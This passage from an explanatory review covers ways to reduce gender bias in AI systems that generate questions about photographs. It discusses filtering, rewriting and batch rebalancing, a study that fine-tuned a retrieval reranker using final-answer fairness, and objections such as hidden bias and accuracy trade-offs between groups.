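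A model's guess about gender may affect its answers even if it doesn't state the guess. In another test, Panda and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 Mini's ordinary answers with answers it wrote for a man and for a woman. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to the version for the gender it had guessed. The team didn't report whether the new instruction changed this.

For a question generator, the equivalent instruction would be to write "the person" unless the image or its text shows something more specific, and not to assume a job, relationship or motive. This tells the model what to write as well as what to avoid. It would probably reduce unsupported pronouns more than biased topics, because a polite question about someone's family would not break the rule if the family were in the picture.

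### Filtering, rewriting and balancing the questions

Filters and rewriting models work on the finished questions, so they can be used with any system design. A filter could discard "Is that his car?", although an ordinary toxicity filter would miss many such questions. A rewriting model could replace the question with "Where might the car be going?"

Filtering can also make an imbalance worse. Suppose a system writes 200 questions about men and 100 about women, and the filter discards 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second because more of the questions about women are stereotyped. This leaves 180 questions about men and 70 about women, so the ratio rises from 2 to about 2.6. Rewriting stereotyped questions instead of discarding them keeps the number of questions the same, but the rewriting model may add new stereotypes.

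Neither method corrects a bias in topics that appears only across many questions. A developer could adapt the idea behind RBA by setting limits on a whole batch of questions, but aim for equality between groups instead of the proportions in the training data. The system would write several candidate questions for each photograph and choose one by its score. If it chose family questions for 30 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men in comparable photographs, the developer could lower the score of family questions for women and raise it for men until the shares matched.

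A drawback is that some people would get the system's second-best question. The system would also have to estimate each person's gender to treat men and women equally, and those estimates could be wrong. Choosing the topic at random before looking at the person, as Dwork and Ilvento suggest for competing tasks, would avoid the estimate but produce more questions that don't suit the picture.

### Whether correcting one component is enough

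Correcting every component separately wouldn't guarantee fair questions, so it may be more practical to adjust one component until the final output improves. Park, Rong and colleagues tested this in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), using a text system with three components. A retriever finds 30 documents, a reranker picks the best five, and a language model uses those five to answer a question. The team changed only the reranker.

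Each test question named two people, a man and a woman, who were both correct answers, so the right reply was "Both". For each topic, the researchers measured

$$GD=P(\text{man only})-P(\text{woman only})$$

where *P* is the share of replies that named just that person. The original system favored men on four topics and women on five. For example, *GD* was +2.1 percentage points for actors and filmmakers and −3.6 for human rights. An average over all the topics would have let these differences cancel out.

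To train the reranker, the team gave the language model one document at a time and sampled five replies. This showed which person each document led the model to choose. On topics where the system favored men, they trained the reranker to prefer documents that led to the woman, and the reverse where it favored women. For a preferred document with score *s<sub>c</sub>* and another with score *s<sub>r</sub>*, the training minimized

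$$-\log\sigma(s_c-s_r),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss shrinks as the preferred document's lead in score grows. A further penalty kept the scores close to their original values, so that the reranker still chose relevant documents.

The average difference per topic, ignoring direction, fell from 1.69 to 0.83 percentage points, a 51 percent drop, while accuracy stayed at about 55 percent. The difference fell by 40 percent on a second dataset that the team hadn't used to train the reranker, and by about a third with two other language models. Both the original and remaining differences were small.

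Each topic needed its own correction. When the team trained one reranker for all nine topics, the average difference rose slightly, to 1.75 points. In another version, they corrected every topic in the direction that most of them needed, and the advantage for men among actors and filmmakers grew from 2.1 to 5.0 points.

The final answers were also a better guide to reducing the bias than the documents were. Balancing the number of documents about men and women increased the difference on the first dataset but reduced it on the second. Fine-tuning the retriever, as Kim and colleagues had done with their embedder, helped much less than changing the reranker.

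The study supports correcting a single component when the final output guides the correction. Its findings apply only partly to question generation, because it used text, multiple-choice answers and questions for which either person was a correct answer.

A captioner could offer several accurate captions for each image, since it can't change a person's gender to offset a bias. For a photograph of a doctor, one caption might mention her reading a chart and another her smiling at a child. A reranker could learn which captions lead to questions about work, and choose between them so that women and men in similar scenes get such questions equally often. Following Park and colleagues, the developer should correct each kind of scene separately.

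If no caption mentions a woman's job, the reranker has nothing better to choose. Rare scenes may also provide too few examples. The difference grew slightly, from 0.46 to 0.58 points, for medicine, the topic with the least training data per question. If the developer later replaced the question writer, the old correction might no longer fit.

### Objections to reducing bias this way

These methods may hide a bias instead of removing it. In Lan and colleagues' LoRA results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, fair answers rose from 75 to 80 percent, but the probabilities for men and women moved further from an even split, with the deviation growing from 0.116 to 0.208. A system that always gives the most likely answer would look fairer even though the preference behind its answers had grown. The bias could reappear if the system sampled its words or if someone fine-tuned the model again.

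Lee and colleagues describe a similar dispute about bias inside models. Some researchers argue that this bias matters only if it reaches users, which it often doesn't. Others reply that nobody understands these models well enough to be sure it won't. The questions a finished generator produces are better evidence of bias than its internal probabilities, as long as the developer tests it with the settings people will use and repeats the test after every change to the model.

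A method can also narrow a gap by making a system worse for the group it served better, as happened in *Freeze and Reveal*. Retraining PaliGemma2's text half raised its accuracy for men in photographs of two people from 45 to 78 percent but lowered it for women from 90 to 72 percent. Overall accuracy rose, and the gap between men and women shrank from 45 percentage points to 6.

Such losses aren't inevitable. When the same team retrained both halves of CLIP, accuracy rose from 41 to 60 percent for men and from 65 to 66 percent for women. Developers should report the result for each group, because the gap between groups can shrink with or without such a loss. The "fairness seesaw" in the title of Lan and colleagues' paper refers to changes across a model's layers rather than this kind of trade-off. The share of fair answers peaked shortly before the last layer and then dropped.

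Finally, neutral wording can leave out facts that matter. Berg and colleagues point out that some links between groups and descriptions are accurate, such as the one between Black Americans and the civil rights marches of the 1960s. If a question about a photograph of such a march avoided mentioning race, it would leave out what the picture is about. LIBRA's corrections can cause a milder form of this problem. In one caption, LIBRA changed a man "wearing a suit" to a man "in a jacket", which is less stereotyped but also less specific.

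Berg and colleagues reply that debiasing should apply only to descriptions that ought to be independent of group, such as "a good person", and that these should be chosen according to how people will use the system. Developers could apply a similar rule to questions, keeping a detail about someone's identity only if the picture or accompanying text supports it and the question needs it. This would allow "How did the bride choose her dress?" for a picture of a wedding but not "Whose wife is she?" for a picture of a woman standing alone at a barbecue.
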